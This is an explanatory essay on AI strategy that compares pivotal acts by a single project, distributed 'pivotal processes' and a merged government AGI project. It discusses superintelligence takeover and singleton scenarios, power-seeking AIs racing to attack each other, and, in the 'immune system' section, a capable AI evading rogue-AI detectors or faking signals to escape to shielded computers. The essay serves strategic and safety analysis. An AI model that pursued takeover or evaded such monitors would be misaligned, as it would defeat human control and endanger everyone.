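# One Superintelligence Project or Many: How Strategy Changes with the Number of Leading Actors

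## What it means for superintelligence to have one centre of power or many

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems, that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thought. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Meta and the start-up Safe Superintelligence Inc. among the companies now openly pursuing it. Writers have long disagreed about how many actors would end up controlling it. A project here means any organisation, company, state programme or coalition that trains and controls its own most advanced AI. On a unipolar path, one project or system gains power that no combination of others can resist, while on a multipolar path several stay strong enough to constrain one another.

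The disagreement matters to anyone who must commit money in advance. Suppose a government has one budget for AI safety. If its advisers expect a single winner, nearly everything depends on whether that winner's system reliably does what its developers intend (the problem of alignment), whether a spy can steal it, who gives it orders and who can overrule them. The government would fund alignment research, security at the leading laboratory and lawyers to work out who governs the people in charge. If the advisers expect ten rivals, making one laboratory safe would leave the other nine unchanged, so the government would instead fund defences against attacks the rivals could mount, ways to verify what each is doing, and agreements that stop them from cutting safety work to keep up.

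Some of these choices are opposites, so a funder who acts on the wrong expectation can do harm as well as waste money. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one, and they recommend measures that make several more likely. They say that readers who think one would be safer should reverse every recommendation.

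A funder need not back the likelier outcome, though. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the source of most of this vocabulary, suggests that activists who want the most impact might plan for cases in which governments and other large players are not paying attention, since a small effort has more effect in those cases. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading guide to the book, adds that activists can try to change whether the large players pay attention.

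Researchers have not studied the two cases equally. *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading guide, takes from Bostrom's chapter 11 the point that predicting a multipolar world requires everything needed to predict a unipolar one, plus an account of how the powerful agents treat one another. The 2026 talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* says that with one AI the task is to solve alignment, while with trillions of them nobody has much idea what would happen. This understates the difficulty of the single-AI case, because even if a superintelligence were perfectly obedient, the question of whom it obeys would remain open.

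### Singletons and decisive leads

The older of the two key terms, "singleton", means a set with one member in set theory. Nick Bostrom (2005) borrowed it in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

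This definition covers more than machines and tyrants. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine powerful enough that no one could thwart its plans. He even counts a moral code, if it tells people to favour those who follow it, has enough followers to make joining worthwhile for holdouts, and is detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of a whole world. A singleton can contain many different agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent singleton might do no more than guarantee security, so discreetly that the inhabitants would hardly notice it in daily life.

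A world with many companies, parties and countries would still be a singleton if some agency above them could stop any challenge to itself, so one cannot recognise a singleton by looking for uniformity.

On Bostrom's account, any singleton could solve global coordination problems. It could end arms races, which are costly even without a war, and prevent a scramble for resources in space. But if a singleton fails at the top, nothing outside it can correct the failure. When one state among many ruins its economy, its citizens can leave, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to a better example next door. A bad singleton might also be permanent if surveillance let it detect every internal challenge. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind, but he gave no date, so his estimate is little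 help to someone planning for the next ten years.

Bostrom's book defines the other term, decisive strategic advantage, as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that what counts as such an advantage depends on the circumstances, since a weapon that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Dominating rivals can also be much harder than destroying them. A state that could flatten every rival's cities, but would lose its own in retaliation, has no decisive strategic advantage.

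Bostrom separates the question of whether a project will gain a decisive strategic advantage from the question of whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton. The undated essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* combines the two. It defines the advantage as the unilateral ability to halt every other actor's development of stronger technology while continuing one's own, together with the plausible political will to do so. It includes political will because a weapon that its owner would never use hardly counts as a path to victory. For example, a plague that spared only a chosen few might bring victory to a terrorist group, but no democracy would release it.

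The early Cold War is a test case for both definitions. According to the essay, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s. Several senior officers advocated a preventive war, but Eisenhower was unwilling to accept the death toll, and the opportunity passed as the Soviet Union acquired bombers and then missiles. Bostrom's definition leaves open whether the United States had the means to dominate the world and chose not to use them, whereas under the essay's definition, its refusal is evidence that it lacked the advantage.

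Bostrom's separation is more useful for planning, because will can change faster than technology. A new leader may take office or, more importantly, the decision may pass from people to a machine. In *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter 5, the journalist Ben Walker attributes American restraint to human considerations and suspects that few of these would restrain a dominant AI. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with a decisive lead would be more likely than a human group to use that lead to form a singleton.

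Researchers disagree about whether any project could get that far ahead. Grace cites Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who observes that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them alone.

### Projects, systems and powers

Writers who discuss whether superintelligence will have one centre of power or many count different things. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count AI systems. In their unipolar scenario, a single superintelligence that seeks power for itself shapes the future. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) also counts AI systems, and its two extremes are one ultimate AI in control of everything and a fairly stable balance among many. Amadori and colleagues count actors, chiefly states, when they describe what they call the dominance doctrine. According to that doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence can easily neutralise all opponents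 while its operators keep control of the machine.

Counting states and counting AI systems can easily give different answers. Suppose five companies each build a superintelligence, all five companies answer to one government, and that government can now defeat every other state. The world is unipolar if we count states, but someone who counts systems will find five and want to know how they interact.

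| Arrangement | Projects | Distinct AI systems | Independent powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs a million copies of one model for its own ends | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One company sells the same model to many rival buyers | 1 | 1 | Many |
| Five companies build their own models under one government | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Twenty states run one joint project | 1 | 1 | 20, or 1 if they can act only together |

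The million copies are the easiest case to misjudge, because whether they form one centre of power or many depends on who controls them. They share the same training, and if one owner directs them all, they also follow the same orders and form a single centre. If they are sold to a million customers, control is divided, even though the software is the same. Grace argues in her notes on Bostrom's chapter 5 that the instances of an AI might together outperform the rest of humanity and still hold no decisive strategic advantage, because different parties control them and they do not act as one unit. She adds that new technologies usually turn out this way. A company might adapt its AI to each buyer's goals, and "its" AI would then have taken over the world while acting on behalf of much of society.

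That reassurance depends on the terms of sale. Customers who reach a model through servers that the company can switch off or alter are only as independent as the company allows, while customers who hold their own copy on their own machines are more fully separate powers. The row for the five companies has a similar weakness. If the government can direct all five systems itself, the companies are better described as one project with five departments.

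The people who build an AI, the people who control the project and whoever makes the AI's own decisions may be three different parties. Amadori and colleagues use the question of who makes the AI's decisions to distinguish the dominance doctrine from the extinction doctrine, whose adherents expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence altogether. Both groups may expect a single winner, but they disagree about whether that winner will be human.

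Leading actors can be counted as projects, systems or powers, and the right count depends on the risk in question. Pressure to cut corners on safety depends on how many projects are competing. The risk from hidden flaws depends on how many distinct systems there are, since copies of one model are likely to share flaws. War, deterrence and treaties depend on how many powers can give orders and refuse them. A government that reports "ten laboratories" has counted only projects.

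### How a path can end somewhere else

The number of contenders during the race also differs from the number left at the end. The draft by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein contains a simple model in which two rivals become one. Two power-seeking AIs go through a takeoff, which runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence. One starts earlier, and the gap between the two starts is the lag. The leader attacks as soon as it can, the follower prepares a defence as soon as it can, and an attack succeeds only if it comes before the defence is complete. Takeoff lasts equally long for both, so it cancels out of the comparison. The leader wins whenever

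attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the follower starts 10 days behind, the leader's attack takes 20 days to plan and carry out, and the follower's defence takes 15. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes on day 20 but the defence would not be ready until day 25, so only the leader remains a contender. If the defence takes only 5 days, it is ready on day 15 and both survive. In the simple version of the model, the leader attacks automatically and the two cannot bargain, so the model shows how a rivalry can collapse but not how often one would.

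Bostrom suggests in chapter 14 (summarised in *Superintelligence 28*) that if a singleton is the default outcome, little collaboration before the transition to superintelligence might lead to a singleton after it, and more collaboration might prevent one. Rivals who refuse to cooperate race until one wins and coordinates everybody, while partners who cooperate early may reach superintelligence together and remain separate powers. Funding international cooperation in the hope of unifying the world could therefore leave it divided.

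A winner can also choose to share. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a version of this in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which Amadori and colleagues quote. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would agree to a regime of non-proliferation and safety norms. The adversaries would accept because they knew they could not win, and the United States would avoid a last desperate attempt by them at sabotage.

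This may not share much power. A winner that promises not to interfere but can withdraw that promise at will is still supreme, and so still a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if a generous one. To create a multipolar outcome, the winner would have to give others something they could use against it, such as their own superintelligence or a veto over the existing one. Walker imagines a digital version of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to place atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union refused. In his version, the dominant nation persuades the others to give up their AI, "ostensibly" for the sake of global unity. The dominant nation could then gain sole power through a plan presented as sharing it.

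Power-sharing is easier to arrange before anyone has won. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* concludes that an enforceable treaty for a "CERN for AI", modelled on the physics laboratory that many European states fund together, would give the leading countries a decisive strategic advantage collectively. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists agreements to share power after the arrival of AGI (AI that matches capable humans across most intellectual work) among the solutions that must be prepared in advance. Bostrom's chapter 14 argues that states bargain more easily while none of them knows who will gain most. At that stage, however, few of them think the matter important enough to bargain over.

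### Five positions and the facts that divide them

There are five broad positions on what to do. Some people want the first project with a safe and sufficiently powerful AI to carry out a pivotal act, a single action that ends the danger of anyone else building an AI that destroys the world. Others would combine the leading efforts into one project and rely on the rules that govern it. Defenders of a multipolar world prefer many systems in different hands, so that each can help check the others. Critics of competition reply that rivalry is itself the danger, because it can drive developers and AI systems towards results that none of them would choose. A fifth group relies on states to restrain one another through deterrence and agreed limits.

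This disagreement is partly about values, and much of the rest is about three questions of fact. The first is whether one project can get far enough ahead of all the others. If none can, a pivotal act makes little sense. The second is whether advanced AI favours attack or defence. A balance among many systems is hard to sustain if one successful attack can destroy everyone else. The third is how many systems must be safe and whether they fail together. A balance offers little protection if all the systems share the same fault.

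## The case for a decisive act by the first project

The best-known argument for a pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, and includes a five-step argument about what the first careful project would have to do.

1. A sufficiently powerful AGI that is not aligned will kill everyone.
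2. The means to build AGI spread. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.
3. One unaligned system is enough. A project that aligns its own AGI and does nothing else has only postponed the disaster until someone less careful catches up.
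4. The first careful project must therefore use its AGI to stop all the others, and it may have as little as three months or as much as two years.
5. An AI too weak to be dangerous cannot do this. If the job did not need superintelligence, people could do it now, and nobody has found a way.

On this view, voluntary restraint would only postpone the deadline. Even if every powerful actor held back, AGI would keep getting cheaper to build, and weaker actors would eventually build it.

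The third step assumes that a safe AGI could not protect everyone from an unsafe one. If it could, the careful project could leave its rivals alone. Someone who expects defence to keep up with attack can therefore accept the first two steps without accepting the third.

Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" strictly, for an event that settles the matter in humanity's favour or makes a good outcome drastically more likely. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon complains that people stretch the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. In most of the debate, the term means shutting down every competing project, but the strict sense also covers acts that shut down nobody. For example, an AI could scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies would do a century of work in less than four days. They might still fail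 to solve alignment, but their chances would be far better than those of fifty people racing the rest of the world at ordinary speed.

### Why the standard example is burning every GPU

Yudkowsky says nobody has named a "weak pivotal act" because none exists. Many people hope for such an act, which an AI could perform while still too limited to be a threat, but which would prevent anyone else from destroying the world a year later. Preventing every other AGI from coming into existence takes a great deal of power, and a system with that much power is not safe merely because it is limited. Burning all the GPUs in the world would stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world. Letting GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter might improve public debate, but the laboratory could still destroy the world six months later.

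He does not recommend burning GPUs, and has said he uses the example because it is unrealistic. It shows roughly how much an act would have to accomplish, and in a comment on a later post he says he also chose it to be frank about how frightening such acts are. Anyone with a gentler proposal can ask whether it would stop every other laboratory, as burning the GPUs would.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, points out that melting the existing GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new ones. It would be pivotal if nanomachines (microscopic robots) melted the GPU farms and then stopped anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU. This would suspend AGI development until whoever controlled the nanomachines lifted the ban.

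### What the first project should do if the argument is right

If the five steps hold, the first project only needs an AI that can carry out a single very large task without killing anyone. The AI does not have to understand and share all human values. The project should look for the sufficient task that is least dangerous and easiest to align an AI to perform, and its alignment researchers should work on that task before anything more ambitious.

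The project also needs time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but the first project will have only as much time as its lead gives it. It also won't be able to retry after a failed attempt with a powerful enough system, because nobody would be left to try again.

The leader therefore has reason to keep its work secret. Suppose it is 24 months ahead and needs 18 months to align its system and carry out the act, which leaves 6 months to spare. If it publishes a method, or a spy steals one, and this saves the nearest rival a year, the lead falls to 12 months and the leader is 6 months short. It then has to abandon the plan or cut 6 months from the alignment work. A closed project with a small, trusted staff would lose less of its lead through publication and theft. It would also be harder for a government to seize, and a state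 that learned of the plan would have strong reason to step in.

The argument also favours delay for everyone except the careful project. Rob Bensinger, who defends pivotal acts, welcomes measures that slow the whole field today, provided they are sane and do not make enemies. But once a careful group is building and aligning an AGI, he would add no step that alignment does not require, because careful groups will already be slower than careless ones. A three-month outside review might prevent a mistake, but it might also use up the time the group needed.

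### Critch's case against planning for it

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion. His first post on the subject, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), deals with plans to have an AGI developer shut down all other AGI projects by force. He counts four kinds of force:

- hacking into competitors' systems and destroying their data
- sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware without directly hurting anyone
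- generating mass media campaigns until the law closes them down
- threatening to do such things unless they stop.

He had heard the argument for this from dozens of people, some of whom were joking. At least a dozen were not.

Critch first argues that such a plan harms the organisation that adopts it, long before it has an AGI to use. The organisation must recruit people who will treat the rest of the world as an adversary, or at least tolerate colleagues who do. Such people find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which then become less willing to help. Distrust also grows inside the organisation once the staff no longer all know one another, because a new employee with ordinary opinions can look like someone who might betray the plan. If the team eventually controls something powerful, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut the team down or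 defend themselves, which is a bad state of mind for deciding whether an AGI is safe.

Employees change jobs and talk, so rivals will learn that one laboratory intends to break into their premises or computers. They will fear for their safety as well as their share of the future, and they will take more risks to build superintelligence first. If Critch is right, a plan meant to end the race makes it more dangerous while it lasts. One commenter doubts that this adds much, because developers already have more than enough reasons to race. That may be true of commercial pressure, but expecting a raid gives a company another reason to hurry.

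Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. He changes only the usual argument's claim that "the group allows" them to keep running, saying instead that "the world allows" it. With that change, it no longer follows that the first developer has to stop them itself. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

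Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI has leaked onto the internet or a country is developing one recklessly. He suggests devices that disable electronics with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, since these would do less damage than explosives. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build these devices themselves. Apart from the effects on staff and rivals, a developer would be relying on its own AGI to plan or carry out an attack on other people's property when that AGI might be deceiving it.

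### A process in place of an act

In June 2022, Critch followed this with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He accepts that humanity needs to change course and agrees with Yudkowsky that no act is both weak and pivotal. He takes this as a reason not to ask any one person, institution or AI system to bring about the whole change. Many actors could each bring about part of it, which he calls a pivotal process.

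His example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and connected household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Building this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but building the same system would be a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters and several states installed them on their own territory.

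Critch thinks the process would be safer because it could proceed piece by piece instead of changing the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be easier, because it would not keep alarming everyone with the prospect of a small group remaking the world, and because no laboratory would have to staff itself with people willing to violate property rights and borders. A chief executive might reasonably worry that such people would leave with an AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. He concedes that coordinating so many actors is very difficult and does not predict that humanity will manage it.

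Bensinger replies that "safer" can mean two things. A project that attempts no pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but someone else may still cause one. He compares this to American regulators blocking COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. The blocked tests harmed nobody, but the lack of testing did far more harm than the tests could have done. He also worries that a plan with many participants has more places to go wrong and that its flaws are harder to see.

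He does not object to looking for processes, but he opposes making pivotal acts a disreputable subject. He argues that even someone who sees only a 10 per cent chance that humanity will need one should want people to have thought about it carefully beforehand, because a team that first considers the idea in the last few weeks will do it badly. This is a fair point about research, but it does not answer Critch's complaint, which concerns companies that build AGI. Academics can study pivotal acts without any laboratory hiring staff to carry one out.

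### Would governments act in time?

Critch's alternative depends on outsiders responding well to a demonstration. In the comments on his first post, Wentworth objected that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, despite plenty of ideas for regulation and plenty of frightening demonstrations. This research alters viruses or bacteria in ways that can make them more contagious or more deadly. He argued that banning it should have been easier than regulating AI, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and no giant industry depends on the research, while AI's worst problems are hard to notice and the economic incentives are enormous.

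Other commenters were less sure that the two cases are alike. One suggested that governments do not feel threatened by pathogens in the way they would by a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow them, since COVID-19 was terrible for people but often left states relatively stronger. Another pointed out that the pandemic had strained politics and economies in both the United States and China, and that a deadlier disease would do worse. A third cited the American restrictions on selling AI-training chips to China, a costly and disruptive policy with no equivalent for dangerous biology.

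The chip restrictions show that governments take AI seriously, but they are weak evidence for Critch's process. A state that wants to win can deny chips to a rival without limiting its own developers. The analogy with gain-of-function research is also only one case, and nobody in the discussion worked out how often governments have acted on comparable dangers. About a year later, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose a little credit for his comment because the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping the work, though there was still no ban on advancing AI and he did not expect one.

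Wentworth's more general argument, which does not depend on biology, was that Critch had listed problems with aiming for a unilateral act without comparing them with the problems of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act alone and leaving out the years of fear and distrust before it. Wentworth replied that he had included them and still thought that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of carrying out a pivotal act by multiple orders of magnitude, which outweighed everything else.

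He gave no calculation for this. "Multiple orders of magnitude" literally means at least a hundredfold, so if a lone project had a 10 per cent chance of carrying out its act, governments acting together would have 0.1 per cent or less. Suppose also that half of the lone projects that went ahead had misjudged their AGI and caused the disaster they meant to prevent. The unilateral plan would then save the world 5 per cent of the time, which is still at least fifty times as often as the joint plan. But if governments also had a 10 per cent chance, and their process carried less danger of that kind, the joint plan would be clearly better. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how governments will behave. The hazards Critch describes affect which plan is better only if governments have a reasonable chance of success.

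The blogger Scott Alexander took a position between the two. He agreed that it might be unwise to found a company to commit a pivotal act, but he thought a well-meaning team that found itself with an AI capable of stopping all other AIs should probably use it. If all well-meaning teams accepted this, they would have no need to race one another, because each would be content for any of the others to get there first. A team deciding whether to act would then weigh the chance that its own AI is unaligned against the chance that someone else builds an unaligned one while it waits. He asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased in this judgement.

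If several teams become able to take a decisive act at similar times, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of its own AI's safety, the team most likely to act first is the one that overestimates how safe its AI is. This would happen even if no team were reckless, and the pressure that Critch describes would make it worse.

### How would an immune system work?

Yudkowsky replied to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* by asking how secure "way more secure" was, and whether AIs with superhuman skill at security would have to rewrite the world's software. He also asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said that until Critch's proposal was less vague, nobody could tell whether it was less scary than burning GPUs.

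Some commenters tried to work out the engineering. One argued that people exaggerate how easily attackers can break into hardware. For instance, Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring bits, works only if the attacker knows the exact machine and can run code on it for long enough. Engineers can make devices nearly unhackable by giving them fixed code, few inputs and several processors that check one another.

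Another commenter replied that a detector of rogue AI could not be so simple. It would have to interpret huge amounts of varied data, and its owners would have to keep updating it as AI changed. An attacker could exploit either requirement. A capable AI might stop the detector from triggering for long enough to move to shielded computers, or it might fake the signal that confirms the emitters have fired. The first commenter suspected that even a non-nuclear pulse emitter would need a warhead with chemical explosives, so a false alarm could mean a missile strike, possibly on another country's territory.

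These problems do not refute Critch's distinction between an act and a process, because he asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would work. But they show that dividing a task among many institutions does not make the finished system harmless. A worldwide network that can destroy any computer is dangerous whoever installed it, although states may be better able to prevent its misuse if each controls its own part.

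### Is there anything between weak and dangerous?

In his fifth step, Yudkowsky rules out an AI that is both strong enough to help and safe to use. The essay *Continuity assumptions* describes the worldview behind this, which it calls "Discrete World". In this world, weak systems will not kill anyone or help solve alignment, while strong systems could help but will kill everyone by default if unaligned. Alignment methods that worked on the weak systems usually fail on the strong ones. Actions are likewise either weak or pivotal.

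If progress is more continuous, developers can use each generation of intermediate systems to make the next one safer. Small measures can also add up. In the discussion of Critch's second post, one critic complained that talk of pivotal acts leads people to ignore such measures, for example a programme with a good chance of persuading 20 per cent of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. He thought there was perhaps a 2 to 5 per cent chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would turn out to be the solution.

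Bensinger said his claim about sudden jumps applied to AGI in particular, not to the world in general. He argued that AGI is a new invention, and that inventions can do things earlier machines could not do at all, just as a washing machine is not a gradual improvement on the chariot. He sees a pivotal act as a specific solution to a specific problem, and he rejected the suggestion that people favour pivotal acts as a last gamble because they are pessimistic.

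The two sides could agree that progress will be smooth and still disagree about strategy. As one reader of *AGI Ruin* observed, smooth progress helps only if AI becomes useful enough before it becomes dangerous. If danger comes first, it will arrive gradually, but people will still have no safe system that can do the job. Much therefore depends on whether developers can build the useful skills without the dangerous ones. One commenter hoped for an AI that was superhuman at designing nanotechnology but no better than a person at hacking or deception. Another expected any system able to design working nanotechnology to be a far better hacker than any human, and able to model its operators. Developers can partly test this by measuring whether dangerous skills appear before or after the useful ones as their systems improve.

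### Would an act that lasts require governing the world?

One commenter on Critch's first post asked what the successful team would do the day after it melted the GPUs. Every government would regard the team as an enemy. Governments would arrest or attack it, then rebuild the chip factories, and the AI race would resume in a more hostile world. To prevent this, the team would need an AI capable of defeating every military. The team would then probably have to become the government or control the existing ones, if only to stop society from collapsing. The point of choosing a limited task was to avoid having to build an AI aligned with human values in general, but an AI that could do all this safely might be about as hard to build.

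Wentworth replied that military power is not strictly necessary. An AGI might use propaganda to persuade governments to accept the ban, or release nanomachines that destroy GPUs, do little else and are very hard to eradicate. He offered these as examples of what was possible, without claiming they were good plans. The commenter answered that propaganda strong enough to control every government amounts to ruling them, and that people would design chips that the nanomachines did not recognise as GPUs.

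This last point is the more serious one for anyone who wants a single, limited act. A machine that enforces a fixed rule fails once people find a way around it, so a lasting ban needs a machine that keeps interpreting what counts as dangerous AI, watching for it and overriding any state that objects. The machine would not need to collect taxes or settle lawsuits, but permanently stopping AGI against the will of states would still create a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if the people who built it never meant to govern anyone.

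Defenders can shorten how long the act has to last. Bensinger's preferred example is to use AGI to create fast-running copies of the best human thinkers, who could monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This would destroy much less property, but the copies would still have to police the world for as long as the danger lasted. If they only did research, they might solve alignment within days, but a rival could ignore their solution and build an unsafe system unless someone stopped it, by consent or by force.

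Shutting down rival projects might not bring the calm that the plan is meant to provide. A post by Thomas Cederborg, listed on LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page, describes what he calls internal time pressure. He imagines an AI that permanently stops all competing projects, and everyone would agree that it had saved the world. Pressure from within the winning side then forces a quick decision about what goals to give a far more powerful successor, and a subtle mistake in those goals could still lead to extinction.

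Another objection is that a decisive act could take too long. One commenter argued that even an AGI would need factories, machinery and supply chains. It might design nanomachines in a day, but people would have to build the equipment to make them, and a government could notice and seize the project in the meantime. Defenders can answer that a superintelligence may find a faster method or need only software. That answer is hard to test, and the plan would then depend on a method that nobody can yet describe.

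### MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI has since put its effort into seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, a policy aim it stated in a strategy update of January 2024. In that update, it ranked policy work and public communication above its own technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for such a halt in a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

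The change is compatible with the first three steps of the 2022 argument. If unaligned AGI is lethal and the means to build it spread, a halt is as urgent as a pivotal act would have been. But the fourth step requires a project that can align a very powerful AI on its first critical try, and anyone who thinks no project will do this has no one to carry out the act. A halt is also open to Yudkowsky's own objection that restraint only delays the deadline. To answer it, a halt would have to bind weaker actors as well as the leaders, and control the chips until alignment was solved.

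That brings MIRI closer to Critch's pivotal process than to the plan he criticised. When Critch proposed in 2022 that humanity should develop ways to shut down dangerous AI hardware, Yudkowsky replied that it sounded "obviously impossible in real life" and told him to get gain-of-function research banned first. Critch answered that he might bet the same way as Yudkowsky if he were watching from outside the universe, but that giving up on mainstream institutions was not productive.

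## The case for one governed project

A pivotal act would let one developer settle the matter for everyone else without anyone's permission. People who dislike that prospect but still want a single project to lead could instead put that project under public control before it becomes powerful. They would merge the leading American efforts, and perhaps those of allied countries, into one project with a legal mandate and public officials in charge.

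Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for one governed project in 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Much of the chapter is a forecast. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people wanted it to. He compared this to March 2020, when the country shut down within weeks of officials dismissing COVID-19, and Congress approved trillions of dollars. He thought the laboratories might form a joint venture with the cloud computing companies and the government, and deal with the Department of Defense much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. He did not expect the government to nationalise them outright.

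His most urgent reason is the risk of theft. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks that once stealing weights becomes the top priority of Chinese intelligence, no private company will be able to protect them on its own. Researchers would have to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and work in a secure facility, and guards would have to protect the data centres from physical attack. He thinks security alone makes a government project necessary.

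Merging would also let the participants use their lead to be more careful. Suppose three American laboratories are each about a year ahead of China but only a month apart from one another. If one pauses for six months to investigate a warning sign, the other two overtake it. A merged project could pause for six months and still be six months ahead of China. It could also train on all three laboratories' chips, which might lengthen the lead.

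Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could achieve the same thing. He expects the critical period to last about a year, with the situation changing every week. Officials might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because alignment tests are ambiguous, just as they learn from intelligence reports that China has stolen the current model. He compares this to fighting a war, and thinks it needs a chain of command.

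Aschenbrenner also cares who is at the top of that chain. He thinks a private chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he would rather rely on courts, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders. He writes that special governance arrangements at AI laboratories collapsed at their first test, apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within a week.

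He models the alliance on the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would provide their part of the chip supply chain, and other allies would add their industry. He suggests the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, since even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. But he admits hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

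*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) has a similar plan and the same gap. It calls for speed because China has announced infrastructure spending of about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for purchasing power. It also calls for oversight because superintelligence would concentrate power more than anything before it. It suggests something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the technology unchecked. The comparison is awkward because the nuclear system is designed to stop a rogue officer and does much less to restrain the president, who can order a strike without anyone else's consent.

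### What would change if the laboratories merged

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) examines how a merger would affect racing (at home and with China), information security, and the concentration of power. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the note.

A single project would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and a government can restrain separate companies through regulation. A merger would also end some useful effects of competition. Rivals look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible. They may also build safer products, if customers want them and can tell the difference.

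The effect on racing with China could go either way. Hadshar and Davidson reason that a country with a long lead feels less pressure to hurry, so an American project that speeds up now might be able to slow down later. Whether the lead would grow depends on several changes at once:

new lead = old lead + time saved by pooling chips − time lost to bureaucracy and weaker innovation − time China gains by reacting

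Suppose the United States leads China by 12 months, pooling saves 6 months and bureaucracy adds 3 months of delay. If China responds by merging its own laboratories and gains 5 months, the American lead falls to 10 months. If China gains only 1 month, the lead grows to 14. Nobody has good estimates for these numbers, and China might also try to slow the American project down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

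A longer lead might also go unused. If politicians justify the merger as the way to beat China, they will find it hard to pause the project at the crucial moment, even with time to spare. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because beating China is also the argument most likely to persuade a government to create the project.

Information security is the other factor that could favor either one project or several. One project has fewer security systems that might fail, more money to spend on each, and better access to government protection. But it is a more valuable target, so foreign spies would attack it earlier and with greater effort. Some exposure also grows with the number of employees and buildings, so a merged project that grew much larger than the separate companies would have been could be easier to break into.

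Suppose each of three laboratories has an independent 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 27 per cent. If any theft would be equally bad, a merged project is safer only if its own chance of theft, under heavier attack, is below 27 per cent. That threshold falls if the government secures all three laboratories itself, or requires them to meet a high standard at their own expense. If this reduced the chance to 3 per cent for each laboratory, the threshold would be about 9 per cent.

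Whether a merger prevents theft may depend on the thief. A terrorist group would probably fail against a harder target, but China has great resources, and the merger would give it a stronger motive to steal. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think a merger is more likely to keep dangerous models from spreading to many actors than to keep them from China.

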